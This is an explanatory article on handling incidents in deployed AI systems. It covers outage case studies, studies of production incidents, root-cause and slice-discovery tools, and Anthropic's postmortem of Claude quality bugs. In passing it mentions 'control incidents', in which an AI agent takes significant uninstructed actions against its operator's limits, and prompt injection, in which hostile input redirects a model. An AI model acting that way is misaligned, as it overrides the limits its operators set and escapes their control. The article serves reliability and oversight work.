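# Incident handling for deployed AI systems: explanations, drill-down views, uncertainty and semi-automated response

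## What counts as an incident in a deployed AI system

Incident handling is the work of noticing that a system in use has gone wrong, limiting the harm and restoring normal service. Online services have had routines for it for decades, built mostly around visible failures, such as a page that does not load or a server that stops answering. Systems based on machine learning can also have silent failures, in which a model keeps answering requests promptly and in the right format but the answers are wrong.

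Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, described an outage on 18 November 2025 in which one fault caused both an obvious failure and a silent one. The company runs a model that gives every request a bot score, which website owners use to block automated visitors. A change to database permissions filled the model's configuration file with duplicate entries, taking it from about 60 input features to more than the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's routing software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so site owners who blocked bots by score would have shut out large numbers of real people.

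### An incident and its neighbours

An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes or threatens harm or loss of service and someone must respond. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) explains why the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, chose the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm. "Vulnerability" and "hazard" describe standing conditions, but the database collects events.

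A software bug is such a standing condition, because a fault in code can exist for years without hurting anyone. Cloudflare's newer routing software already contained the code that crashed on an oversized file, but the incident began at 11:28 UTC, when customers' traffic started to fail.

A distribution shift is a change in the data a deployed model receives compared with the data it was built on, and it can cause an incident even when there is no bug. In the talk *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021), who founded Google's reliability team for machine learning, describes an invented case. An online yarn shop gets complaints about "weird" search results, and its revenue falls. The model's configuration is stable, its training is up to date and the servers return no errors. Warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of it has almost nothing in stock.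 Someone must act because the shop is losing money, but no earlier version of the model would help. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a chapter from a handbook on reliable machine learning, treats this connection to real-world situations and user behaviour as the most important way such incidents differ from other outages.

A near-miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. The boundary between a near-miss and an incident is partly a matter of convention. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, separates near-misses from "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's limits. US computer security law draws the line earlier and already counts an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" information as an incident. Under the definition above, an event is an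 incident if someone had to step in. An operator who withdraws a faulty model minutes before it does damage has therefore handled an incident, but if a routine release check blocks the same model, that is a near-miss.

Whether an incident must involve actual harm changes the statistics a good deal. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. A generative system had itself acted in 336 of them. Counting only those that involved actual harm would reduce that number to 81, or 24%.

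A security breach requires someone to gain access or control without authority. Google's crisis staff distinguish such breaches from model failures. In *Expect the unexpected*, a Google talk at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, on 14 May 2026, Kumakaw defined cybersecurity incidents as those that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. These incidents, such as malware, can affect any product. AI incidents involve a model's output and logic, such as a hallucination (a fluent statement with no basis) or misinformation that someone generates with the model. Kumakaw added a mixed class, the "AI-connected" cyber incident, for cases like automated phishing or prompt injection, where hostile text in a model's input redirects what the model does.

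At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed a similar division for US guidance, between incidents where AI is the target of an attack and those where its use or malfunction causes the harm. The boundary depends on the provider's own rules. McGregor pointed out that misuse becomes a security incident once a hosted model has guardrails that should have refused the request. Cloudflare's outage fits none of these categories well, because it made services unavailable without an attacker and part of the damage was wrong scores from a model.

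An incident's category determines whom to call and which instructions apply. Raunak and Cihon planned to update existing security guidance for attacks on AI and to make separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the workshop's results, still lists the division of responsibility among model developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.

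### The stages of handling

Handling runs through detection, triage, diagnosis, containment, recovery and review, though the stages overlap and their order can change.

Either a monitor or a person detects an incident. A monitor is an automatic check that raises an alert when a measured quantity crosses a limit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Microsoft that opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes. A lower limit or a shorter window would make the check more sensitive but raise more false alarms. The check counts only failed calls, so it misses wrong answers that arrive without an error. In Underwood's story, the support desk and the finance department notice the trouble days after it began.

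The operator is the person on duty who watches the system and responds when it fails. During triage, the operator decides how serious the incident is and which team takes it. That team then diagnoses the incident by searching logs, settings and recent changes for the cause. With machine learning, diagnosis involves more people. The engineer in the yarn story talks to support, finance, modelling engineers, reliability engineers and retail managers, then compares 100,000 user queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Reading those queries is a privacy risk, and Underwood recommends that engineers have no access by default and that privacy experts review any emergency access afterwards.

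Containment is action that stops or limits harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. A common form is the rollback, which returns a model, prompt, configuration or code to an earlier version. At Cloudflare, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after it began. The system kept recovering and failing again, because a job rebuilt the configuration file every five minutes and at first only some of the new files were faulty. Cloudflare's status page, which does not run on the company's own infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. Both led some of the team to suspect an attack. At 13:05, before they had settled on the cause, engineers moved two affected services to an older version of the routing software, where the same fault did less damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the configuration file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped new copies from spreading,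 and by 14:30 an earlier, sound version was in place everywhere.

Recovery took until 17:06. Engineers had to restart services that were stuck in a bad state, and a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard after the main fault was gone. The last step is a review, in which the people involved write down the timeline, the cause and what they will change. Cloudflare's planned changes included more "kill switches", controls that turn off one feature across the whole network.

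Large incidents also need a coordinator who leaves the technical repair to others. In Kumakaw's account of the role at Google, this person assembles the response teams, keeps one live document as the agreed record, informs executives, sets priorities and looks for effects on other products. Notifying the authorities is a separate duty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes reporting as a formal notice to a government body after the event in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It warns against assuming that a duty to report makes an organization able to respond.

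Operators set up runbooks and canary releases before an incident. A runbook, or troubleshooting guide, lists the steps for handling a known type of incident. A canary release sends a new version to a small share of traffic first, so that operators can compare it with the old one before going further. Cloudflare sent its bot-detection file to the entire network every few minutes because bots change their tactics quickly, which left little time for such a comparison. A canary release also protects only against problems that the comparison measures, so a version that returns wrong answers without errors will pass if operators compare only error rates.

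### Microsoft's generative-AI incidents, 2020 to 2024

Chen and colleagues made the most complete comparison of AI incidents with ordinary ones, using the internal incident database at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for its cloud customers. They selected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that engineers had already mitigated or resolved, and that either belonged to a generative-AI service or had words such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. They compared these with an equally large set from Microsoft's other cloud services.

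They studied symptoms, causes and fixes in a much smaller sample of high-severity incidents that had a detailed root cause and no sign of a false alarm. Two researchers labelled these by hand. They developed the categories on 40% of the sample, checked them on 20% and measured their agreement on the remaining 40%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for symptoms, 0.93 for causes and 0.89 for fixes in the best of several rounds.

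| | Generative-AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among human reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| High-severity incidents ended by an ad-hoc fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

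So the monitors on generative-AI services missed more incidents and also raised false alarms more often. Changing their alert thresholds would have improved one of these figures and worsened the other, which suggests that the monitors were measuring the wrong things. Chen and colleagues note that many were adapted from monitors for other kinds of service. Detection by people also slightly slowed the next stage, assigning the incident to a team. Monitor alerts reached the right team at the first attempt in 90.7% of cases, compared with 85.7% for incidents that people reported.

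Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long as in other services, and it took longer for every type of fix. The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which does not match its own averages.

Among the high-severity incidents, 49.8% showed up as degraded performance and 35.7% as failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the service returned a bad result without an error (10.7% were poor or inappropriate responses and 3.8% were content filter malfunctions). These silent failures are too few to explain why people had to report so many incidents. Even if users had found all of them, and the share were the same among lesser incidents, more than 23 of the 38.3 percentage points would remain, so much of the gap must come from weak monitoring of ordinary breakdowns.

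Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the incidents, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use of the service by customers 14.1% and operator errors 12.7%. The same symptom could have several of these causes. Gibberish from a model, for instance, could come from a faulty graphics processor.

Code changes ended only 7.6% of the incidents, although code bugs had caused about three times that share. A code change has to go through design, testing and release, so engineers under time pressure look for something faster and leave the bug for later. Ad-hoc fixes, such as blocking one abusive user, ended 22.4% of the incidents, rollbacks 15.2%, configuration changes 13.0%, infrastructure repairs or additions 12.1%, and action by customers or partners 10.0%. The remaining 19.7% recovered without intervention.

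Incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner than those without one. Chen and colleagues conclude that guides speed up mitigation, but the data only show a correlation. Engineers write guides for problems they already know how to solve, so incidents with a guide are likely to be easier. Monitor alerts also often link to a guide, and incidents detected by a monitor tend to come with a named service and diagnostic data. In the Microsoft alert mentioned above, the attached data already pointed to expired access keys. A fair test would compare the same type of incident before and after someone wrote a guide for it.

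The whole study also relies on data from one company, which withheld the number of incidents and the real length of a time unit. It covers an early period, when 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, so the table partly compares young services with mature ones. The study included high-severity incidents only if they had a detailed root cause. This excluded incidents that nobody managed to explain, which probably include many vague complaints about quality.

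### What later studies add

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. Automatic checks caught 115 of them, about 74%, before any customer complained. People had to find the other 26%, compared with 38.3% in the earlier study, but this difference doesn't establish an improvement because the newer sample contains only severe incidents and has no comparison group. The sample also provides almost no evidence about silent failure, because the table of error codes accounts for all 156 incidents. Each incident therefore produced an error somewhere, but monitors still missed a quarter of them.

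The fixes were broadly similar in the two studies. In 48% of the newer incidents, engineers took no action beyond watching, and 28% needed a "hotfix", an urgent change to code or configuration. Ranganathan and colleagues also report that a quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and longer than about 49 hours in May.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, 51% of which were silent failures. Detection took 4.2 days on average for silent failures and 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that turns documents into numerical vectors for search, but the system still encoded users' questions with the old model. The search returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user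 complained.

The 51% figure does not estimate how common silent failures are in general, because 97 of the incidents come from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies, with no sampling plan. Some details are also doubtful. For example, one showcase incident depends on a difference between 0.85 and 0.85000000000000001, which double-precision arithmetic stores as the same number. The gap between days and minutes is more believable than either exact figure, because it follows from what the usual monitors measure. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a related finding that over 35% of 929 bugs in five engines that run language models caused wrong outputs, hangs or other symptoms short of a crash.

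*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents from an eight-week study of one personal-assistant system, all chosen because they were silent. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of them. In one case, a malformed character broke a request, and the resulting error messages ended up in a store of text that a language model was to summarise. The model turned them into a confident report on a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. An older program would probably have passed on the error text unchanged, and a reader would have recognised it.

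People discovered about 70% of Wu's incidents by reading the output and noticing something odd. This percentage comes from one system with one human operator, who also classified the incidents with the help of an AI model, so it may not apply to other systems. It does point in the same direction as the Microsoft figures. An operator often has to start from a remark like "this digest looks shallow", which Wu lists among those that led to a discovery. Such a remark includes no error code and doesn't identify which component failed, when the problem began, or how many other outputs it affected.

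## Drill-down views: finding which part of the traffic has failed

An operator who has only a vague complaint or a single figure that has dropped first needs to know which requests went wrong. Drill-down means breaking an aggregate figure into parts to find where a change comes from. For example, the operator might split the day's wrong answers by region, then by client version, and compare each part with its normal level. Each part is called a slice, which means a subset of the traffic that someone can describe.

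Finding the slice locates a fault but doesn't explain it. *Adtributor*, by Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues, describes incidents in a very large advertising system. In one, the number of ads shown per search fell, and drill-down led to searches for "pope" and "papal election". A person still had to recognise that a papal election was under way and that advertisers rarely bid on such searches. In another, revenue fell because users of one web browser saw no ads. The cause was a mistake in a configuration file, which engineers could correct, whereas nobody could do anything about the election. The location can still be enough for containment, because an operator can withdraw a faulty client version before anyone has found the bug in it.

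### The Adtributor algorithm

A person can drill down by hand when there are only a few attributes. The advertising system had 33, some with thousands of values, so Bhagwan and colleagues automated the search. Their tool, Adtributor, starts when a monitor detects that a total differs too much from its forecast, which is based on eight weeks of history and allows for the time of day and the day of the week. The basic method works on quantities that can be added up, such as revenue or counts.

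Explanatory power is the part's change divided by the total change:

explanatory power = (actual part − forecast part) / (actual total − forecast total)

The values for all parts of one attribute add up to 100%. A single part can exceed 100%, or be negative if it moved in the opposite direction to the total.

Surprise measures how far a part's share of the total departs from its forecast share. If p is the forecast share and q the actual share, then:

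surprise = ½ [p log₂(2p/(p+q)) + q log₂(2q/(p+q))]

This is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. Its sum over all parts of an attribute is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard 0-to-1 measure of how much two distributions differ.

Succinctness is the number of parts in an explanation, and fewer is better. Finding the best set of parts can take exponential time, so Adtributor uses a shortcut:

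1. For each attribute, sort the parts by surprise, highest first.
2. Go down the list and keep each part that explains more than 10% of the total change by itself.
3. Stop when the kept parts together explain more than 67%. They become the candidate for that attribute. An attribute that never reaches 67% drops out.
4. Rank the candidates by their total surprise and show the top three.

Suppose an AI service should give 10,000 answers an hour that an automatic check marks as correct, and the number falls to 9,000. The service has two regions and two client versions.

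| Part | Forecast | Actual | Forecast share | Actual share | Explanatory power | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Region B | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Version 1 | 8,000 | 7,950 | 80% | 88.3% | 5% | 0.0015 |
| Version 2 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 20% | 11.7% | 95% | 0.0080 |

Each region accounts for 500 of the 1,000 missing answers, or half the fall. Each also supplies half of the correct answers, as forecast, so neither is surprising. The algorithm needs both regions together to pass the 67% threshold, and that candidate covers the whole service. Client version ranks first because version 2 lost 950 answers, passes both thresholds alone and has the highest surprise. Version 1's share of correct answers is larger than forecast only because version 2's shrank, and version 1 explains 5% of the fall, which is below the 10% threshold.

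In this example, succinctness alone would also have picked version 2, but Bhagwan and colleagues constructed a case where it would pick the wrong explanation. Revenue drops from $100 to $50. One data centre accounts for $47 of the loss, or 94%, and phones and tablets together account for $49, or 98%. The data centre is the shorter explanation, but its share of revenue was 94% both before and after the drop, while the share from phones and tablets fell from 50% to 2%. Ranking by surprise therefore puts device type first, which fits a fault that stops ads on phones and tablets everywhere.

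The team tested Adtributor on 128 real alerts from two weeks in September 2013, after people had removed the false alarms. In 118 cases, its top three included exactly the attribute and parts that human troubleshooters had chosen. On closer inspection of the other ten, Adtributor was right in four and the troubleshooters were right in five, with one case unclear. Counting those four as correct gives the published accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 20% for a version that didn't use surprise. The tool took three to five minutes per alert, while people took 73 minutes on average for the same step.

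An operator who acted only on the top suggestion would have been right in 85 of the 128 cases, or 66%. The comparison also favours the tool a little. The tool's two thresholds came from the troubleshooters' own practice, which makes exact matches more likely. The team also rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake that the tool and the troubleshooters both made still counts as a success.

An earlier ten-day pilot was only partly successful because some advertisers change their budgets often. When one did so just before an unrelated fault, Adtributor could wrongly identify that advertiser as the cause. The team largely fixed this by giving recent large changes more weight in the forecast.

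### Combinations of attributes

Adtributor considers one attribute at a time. Bhagwan and colleagues justified this with about a year of alerts, in which causes involving several attributes together were very rare. Such causes may not be as rare in other services. *Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a burst of web errors at a large internet company that affected one type of client software, in one data centre, for one group of provinces. Operators needed an hour to find that combination. In tests on thousands of simulated faults, Adtributor scored zero whenever the cause combined two or three attributes.

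Li and colleagues' own tool, PSqueeze, relies on a regularity they call the ripple effect: everything that one fault touches tends to change by the same proportion. The tool splits the traffic into its smallest parts, one for each combination of all attributes, and gives each a deviation score:

deviation = (forecast − actual) / (forecast + actual)

In the example above, suppose version 2 fails equally in both regions. Its correct answers in each region then fall from 1,000 to 525, a deviation of 0.31, while version 1's fall from 4,000 to 3,975, a deviation of 0.003. PSqueeze groups small parts with similar deviations, since they probably share a cause. It then looks for a short description of each group, trying single attributes first, then pairs, then triples.

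To compare descriptions, PSqueeze computes a potential score, which is close to 1 if everything inside the description changed by the same proportion and everything outside it stayed near its forecast. In the example, "Version 2" scores 0.95. "Region A" scores −0.25 because it mixes a part that barely changed with one that nearly halved, and because region B fell just as much.

Over all 5,400 simulated faults, PSqueeze beat the other research groups' methods by at least 33% on the F1 score, which combines the share of reported causes that are correct with the share of true causes found. But Li and colleagues generated those faults with the ripple effect built in, which suits their method. They also injected 73 faults into an open-source train-booking system without assuming the ripple effect, and PSqueeze still did best, with somewhat lower scores.

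One of the bank cases in the PSqueeze paper shows how much time localisation could save. The success rate of calls to a system dropped at 9:00, and the possible attributes included 815 agencies and 339 servers. The operators searched for two hours without finding the cause, then rolled back the entire system, which happened to fix the problem. An operator spent two more hours tracing the failure to a bug in the new software for one type of service. PSqueeze later identified that service type within seconds. Like the other cases in the paper, this was a rerun on stored logs, so it doesn't show whether operators would have trusted the answer during the incident.

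### Many comparisons

A search across combinations will find some parts of the traffic that look abnormal only by chance. One of Li and colleagues' datasets has only five attributes but contains 15,324 combinations. A check with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 150 of them when nothing is wrong. The problem is worst for small parts, because one with a forecast of five orders will often receive four or six. PSqueeze allows for this by assigning such a part to several groups with different probabilities. Apriori, an older method in the same comparison, found the true cause of one bank incident but also listed 55 wrong combinations.

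Adtributor avoids most of these false hits by ignoring any part that explains less than 10% of the change, but this means it can miss a small group of users for whom the service has failed completely. Human operators made the same mistake in the web-error case, where they overlooked another combination with a severe burst of errors because it made up only a small fraction of the total. PSqueeze found it afterwards. Lower thresholds would catch more such groups but also more noise, so an operator who finds a suspicious small slice should check it again on later traffic that was not used in the search.

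### Rates and changes in the mix of traffic

Many of the figures that operators watch are rates, such as the share of answers that are correct. Rates do not add up across parts, and a rate can fall overall while it rises in every part. This is Simpson's paradox. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, illustrate it with two data centres:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | 40 of 50 succeed (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
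| Data centre 2 | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Total | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 100 of 150 (66.7%) |

The paper gives 95% for data centre 1 after the change, but 45 of 50 is 90%. The success rate rose at both centres, but the overall rate fell by 4.8 percentage points because requests to the weaker centre increased from 20 to 100. An operator who drills down by success rate alone will find no problem at either centre.

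For rates, Adtributor takes each part in turn, replaces its forecast with its actual figures, keeps the other parts at their forecasts, and measures how far the overall rate moves. It then scales the results to add up to 100%. In this example, data centre 1 alone would raise the rate by 7.1 points and data centre 2 alone would lower it by 8.1. The two nearly cancel, so scaling inflates them to −750% and 850%. These percentages point to the right data centre but are hard to interpret.

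Zhou and colleagues, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, instead divide the change so that the contributions add up exactly without scaling. They use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. For a rate, the calculation moves all the counts gradually from their old values to their new ones and assigns to each count the change it produces. It also separates the effect of successes from the effect of requests. Data centre 1 then contributes +4.8 points and data centre 2 contributes −9.5. Within data centre 2, extra successes add 42.9 points and extra requests subtract 52.4, which points the operator to the jump in traffic.

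Even an exact division is easy to misread. The paper applies the method to graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44.5% of male and 30.4% of female applicants got in. Department A makes the largest negative contribution to the women's rate, −6.8 points, although it admitted 82% of the women who applied and only 62% of the men. Its contribution is negative because it was easy to get into and far fewer women than men applied. Zhou and colleagues warn readers not to take this numerical decomposition for a cause. An operator would need to see each part's own rate next to its contribution.

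Zhou and colleagues also put their calculation into five existing localisation tools and ran them on 135 real anomalies from an online video service. The anomalies were in the share of viewers whose video stalled, and operators had already investigated them. All five tools' F1 scores improved. R-Adtributor, which extends Adtributor to several attributes, went from 0.10 to 0.12, and RobustSpot from 0.40 to 0.42. The gains were larger for AutoRoot, which went from 0.26 to 0.51, Hotspot, from 0.04 to 0.37, and Squeeze, the predecessor of PSqueeze, from 0.04 to 0.27. These are the best results from three variants of the calculation, so a user should expect slightly smaller gains.

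The starting scores are as informative as the gains. Squeeze had done well on many of Li and colleagues' simulated faults but almost always failed on these real ones. Even the best tool in the test reached only about 0.5. The high accuracy figures in this field therefore depend heavily on the data, and a team should test a tool on its own past incidents before relying on it.

### Causes that no recorded attribute captures

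A drill-down can only point to attributes that someone recorded and included. If the real cause is not among them, most tools still return their best candidate, which can mislead the operator. The relevant attribute can be the group of servers that handled a request, as it was when some requests to Anthropic's Claude models went to the wrong servers.

PSqueeze tries to detect this situation. If even the best description of some group has a low potential score, it warns that the cause may involve a missing attribute. It learns the threshold for a low score from past faults, or uses 0.8 if there are too few. When Li and colleagues deleted attributes from their simulated data, the warnings reached an average F1 score of 0.90. They worked less well when a remaining attribute was closely related to the deleted one and could stand in for it.

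At one bank, transactions became slow shortly after midnight. The analysts had left return code and transaction code out of the analysis because these attributes had hundreds of values. PSqueeze and several other tools then flagged almost every message queue in the system, which was too broad to be useful. PSqueeze also gave its warning, because the lowest score, 0.81, was below the limit it had learned from earlier faults. The default limit of 0.8 would not have triggered the warning. With all attributes included, PSqueeze found that the slow transactions had return code 0014.

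The problem is worse for language and images, because the property that matters is often the meaning of the input, which no log column records. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found that almost all the slices used existing labels or simple properties such as text length. Their tool, SemSlicer, lets a user name a topic and has a language model decide which examples belong to it. By contrast, a keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer to Muslims only by mentioning Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

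They tested it on four datasets with 26 known slices. The most accurate fully automatic version assigned examples to slices with an average F1 score of 72%. Sorting 6,000 comments took about 15 minutes and cost $1.70 per slice. This version found all seven slices on which a model did significantly worse than average, with one false positive. The significance test used a 5% level for each slice separately, so one or two of the 26 could have appeared significant by chance, including some of the seven counted as real.

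In a case study with one researcher, the slice for "gender" contained many texts that merely used gendered pronouns. The researcher realised they were interested in power imbalance instead and asked for a new slice. An operator can refine slices the same way during an incident, but only after suspecting roughly the right topic.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery algorithms look for weak slices that nobody has suggested. Starting from a set of examples with known correct answers, they convert each example into a vector, so that similar examples lie close together, and search for clusters where the model makes many mistakes. A person then looks at a cluster and describes what its members have in common. For example, a developer of self-driving cars might conclude that a model misses stop signs in snow.

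In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are correct. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object, such as trains and broccoli. Each algorithm supplied 20 slices, and 20 random selections of the model's errors served as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 slices without knowing where they came from. For each slice, they looked at 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model seemed to do badly. Three different students saw each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

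The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that fitted each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on them. They called a hypothesis correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy on that kind of object. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 hypotheses.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
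| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs matching the hypothesis, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over the baseline in correct hypotheses was statistically significant. Students also found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. But for these slices, hypotheses that fitted more of the photographs were not significantly more likely to be correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these slices. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

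The likely reason is that the algorithms select for errors. A slice might contain 15 photographs of aeroplanes in fog that the model got wrong and leave out 100 that it got right, so the model has no particular trouble with fog. An operator who blocked or rerouted foggy images would inconvenience users without fixing the fault. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend checking every hypothesis on further examples, including ones that might contradict it.

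The students worked for up to an hour on familiar kinds of photograph, without the pressure of an incident. Operators who know their own service might do better, or might see the fault they expect. The accuracy figures also exclude the 44 hypotheses without enough matching photographs, which probably include the narrowest descriptions.

Later algorithms have improved on Domino in benchmarks. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each example to its nearest neighbours and measures a slice's coherence by how many of those links stay inside it. Its algorithm looks for a slice of limited size with high error and many internal links. In a benchmark of models with known weak slices, 61% of the algorithm's top ten examples belonged to the true slice when a rare type of example caused the weakness, compared with 53% for Domino. When a misleading correlation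 caused it, the figures were 47% and 36%.

These results show that the algorithm is better at recovering known groups of examples, but not that people describe those groups correctly. Johnson and colleagues' study gives a reason to doubt that more coherent slices are enough for that. All these methods also require information about which outputs were wrong. In live services, that information often arrives late or not at all, so slice discovery is better suited to tests before a release, or to a sample of traffic that people have already checked, than to the first minutes of an incident.

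### Following the data upstream

Drill-down by attribute helps an operator identify which requests failed. The operator can also drill down through the processing steps behind a prediction. Data lineage is the record of those steps. It shows which source tables feed which transformations, and which transformations produce a model's inputs.

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups on how teams trace faults in practice, with 37 participants from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The participants described real incidents step by step, including how they noticed the problem and what information they used to find the cause. The researchers did not check these accounts against dashboards or incident tickets.

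Teams in two of the seven sessions had lineage graphs, which their data-processing software drew automatically. One team noticed that a model was receiving fewer samples than usual, followed the graph through the filters applied to the data and quickly found the one responsible. Most of the other teams relied on memory and on asking colleagues. At a financial technology company, a configuration change in the intake of source data passed through several stages before it appeared as an increase in false positives. The team took about two weeks to trace the increase back to the change. These two incidents illustrate the value of a lineage graph, but they also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't establish how much a graph helps.

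A lineage graph shows where to look, and version records can then show what changed there. The teams generally had such records for code, configurations and table layouts, but did not connect them to their alerts. One participant said of a configuration version that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden shift in the data. A display that marks new versions on the same time axis as the alert would show when a change came just before it. Such a change is not always the cause of the fault, as with the advertisers' budgets in the Adtributor pilot.

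Split ownership adds to the difficulty, because data engineers often watch the source tables while a separate team watches the model. A fault can pass from one area to the other without triggering an alert. Participants wanted checks at every such boundary, but those who already had many checks complained of false alarms. One team reduced false alarms by acting on a shift only when several measures move together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of the model's predictions. A participant reported a much cleaner signal but gave no figures. However, the team will respond late to a fault that affects only one measure.

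In four of the seven sessions, teams tracked their figures separately for groups such as countries or types of customer. This helps to separate faults from ordinary events, because a national holiday affects sales in only one country. In one incident, a model's output probabilities shifted, and the team found that some subgroups had more false positives and others more false negatives, but all of them had changed. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in a system that the model depended on. If all subgroups had lost the same proportion of correct answers, Adtributor would have had little evidence for locating the fault, because no subgroup's share would have changed, as with the two regions in the worked example. A person who knows the service can take a change in every subgroup as a reason to stop dividing the traffic and look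 at what all the requests have in common.

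## Three investigations of language models that got worse

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, have published accounts of three silent failures in their models. The accounts contain enough dates and figures to judge whether a drill-down view would have located the faults sooner. Both companies explained their own mistakes using logs that outsiders can't see, so most of what follows relies on their word.

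### Claude, August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, a bug in Anthropic's routing software began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company was preparing those servers for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users complained about quality in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

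Two more faults followed in late August. On the 25th, engineers put a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Models on those servers occasionally chose tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. On the 26th, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the chips' compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

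On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread its load sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one person could get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message.

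The reports contradicted one another, and the three faults differed in their symptoms and in the models and platforms they affected. This looked to Anthropic like random, inconsistent degradation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the load change, which seemed unremarkable.

Anthropic's standard tests didn't reveal the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still gives a good answer. Privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Unlike the engineer in Underwood's yarn-shop story, who could read customers' queries, Anthropic's engineers often lacked the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault.

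The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the model was set to always choose it. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens first.

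The 26 August code corrected the precision problem, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

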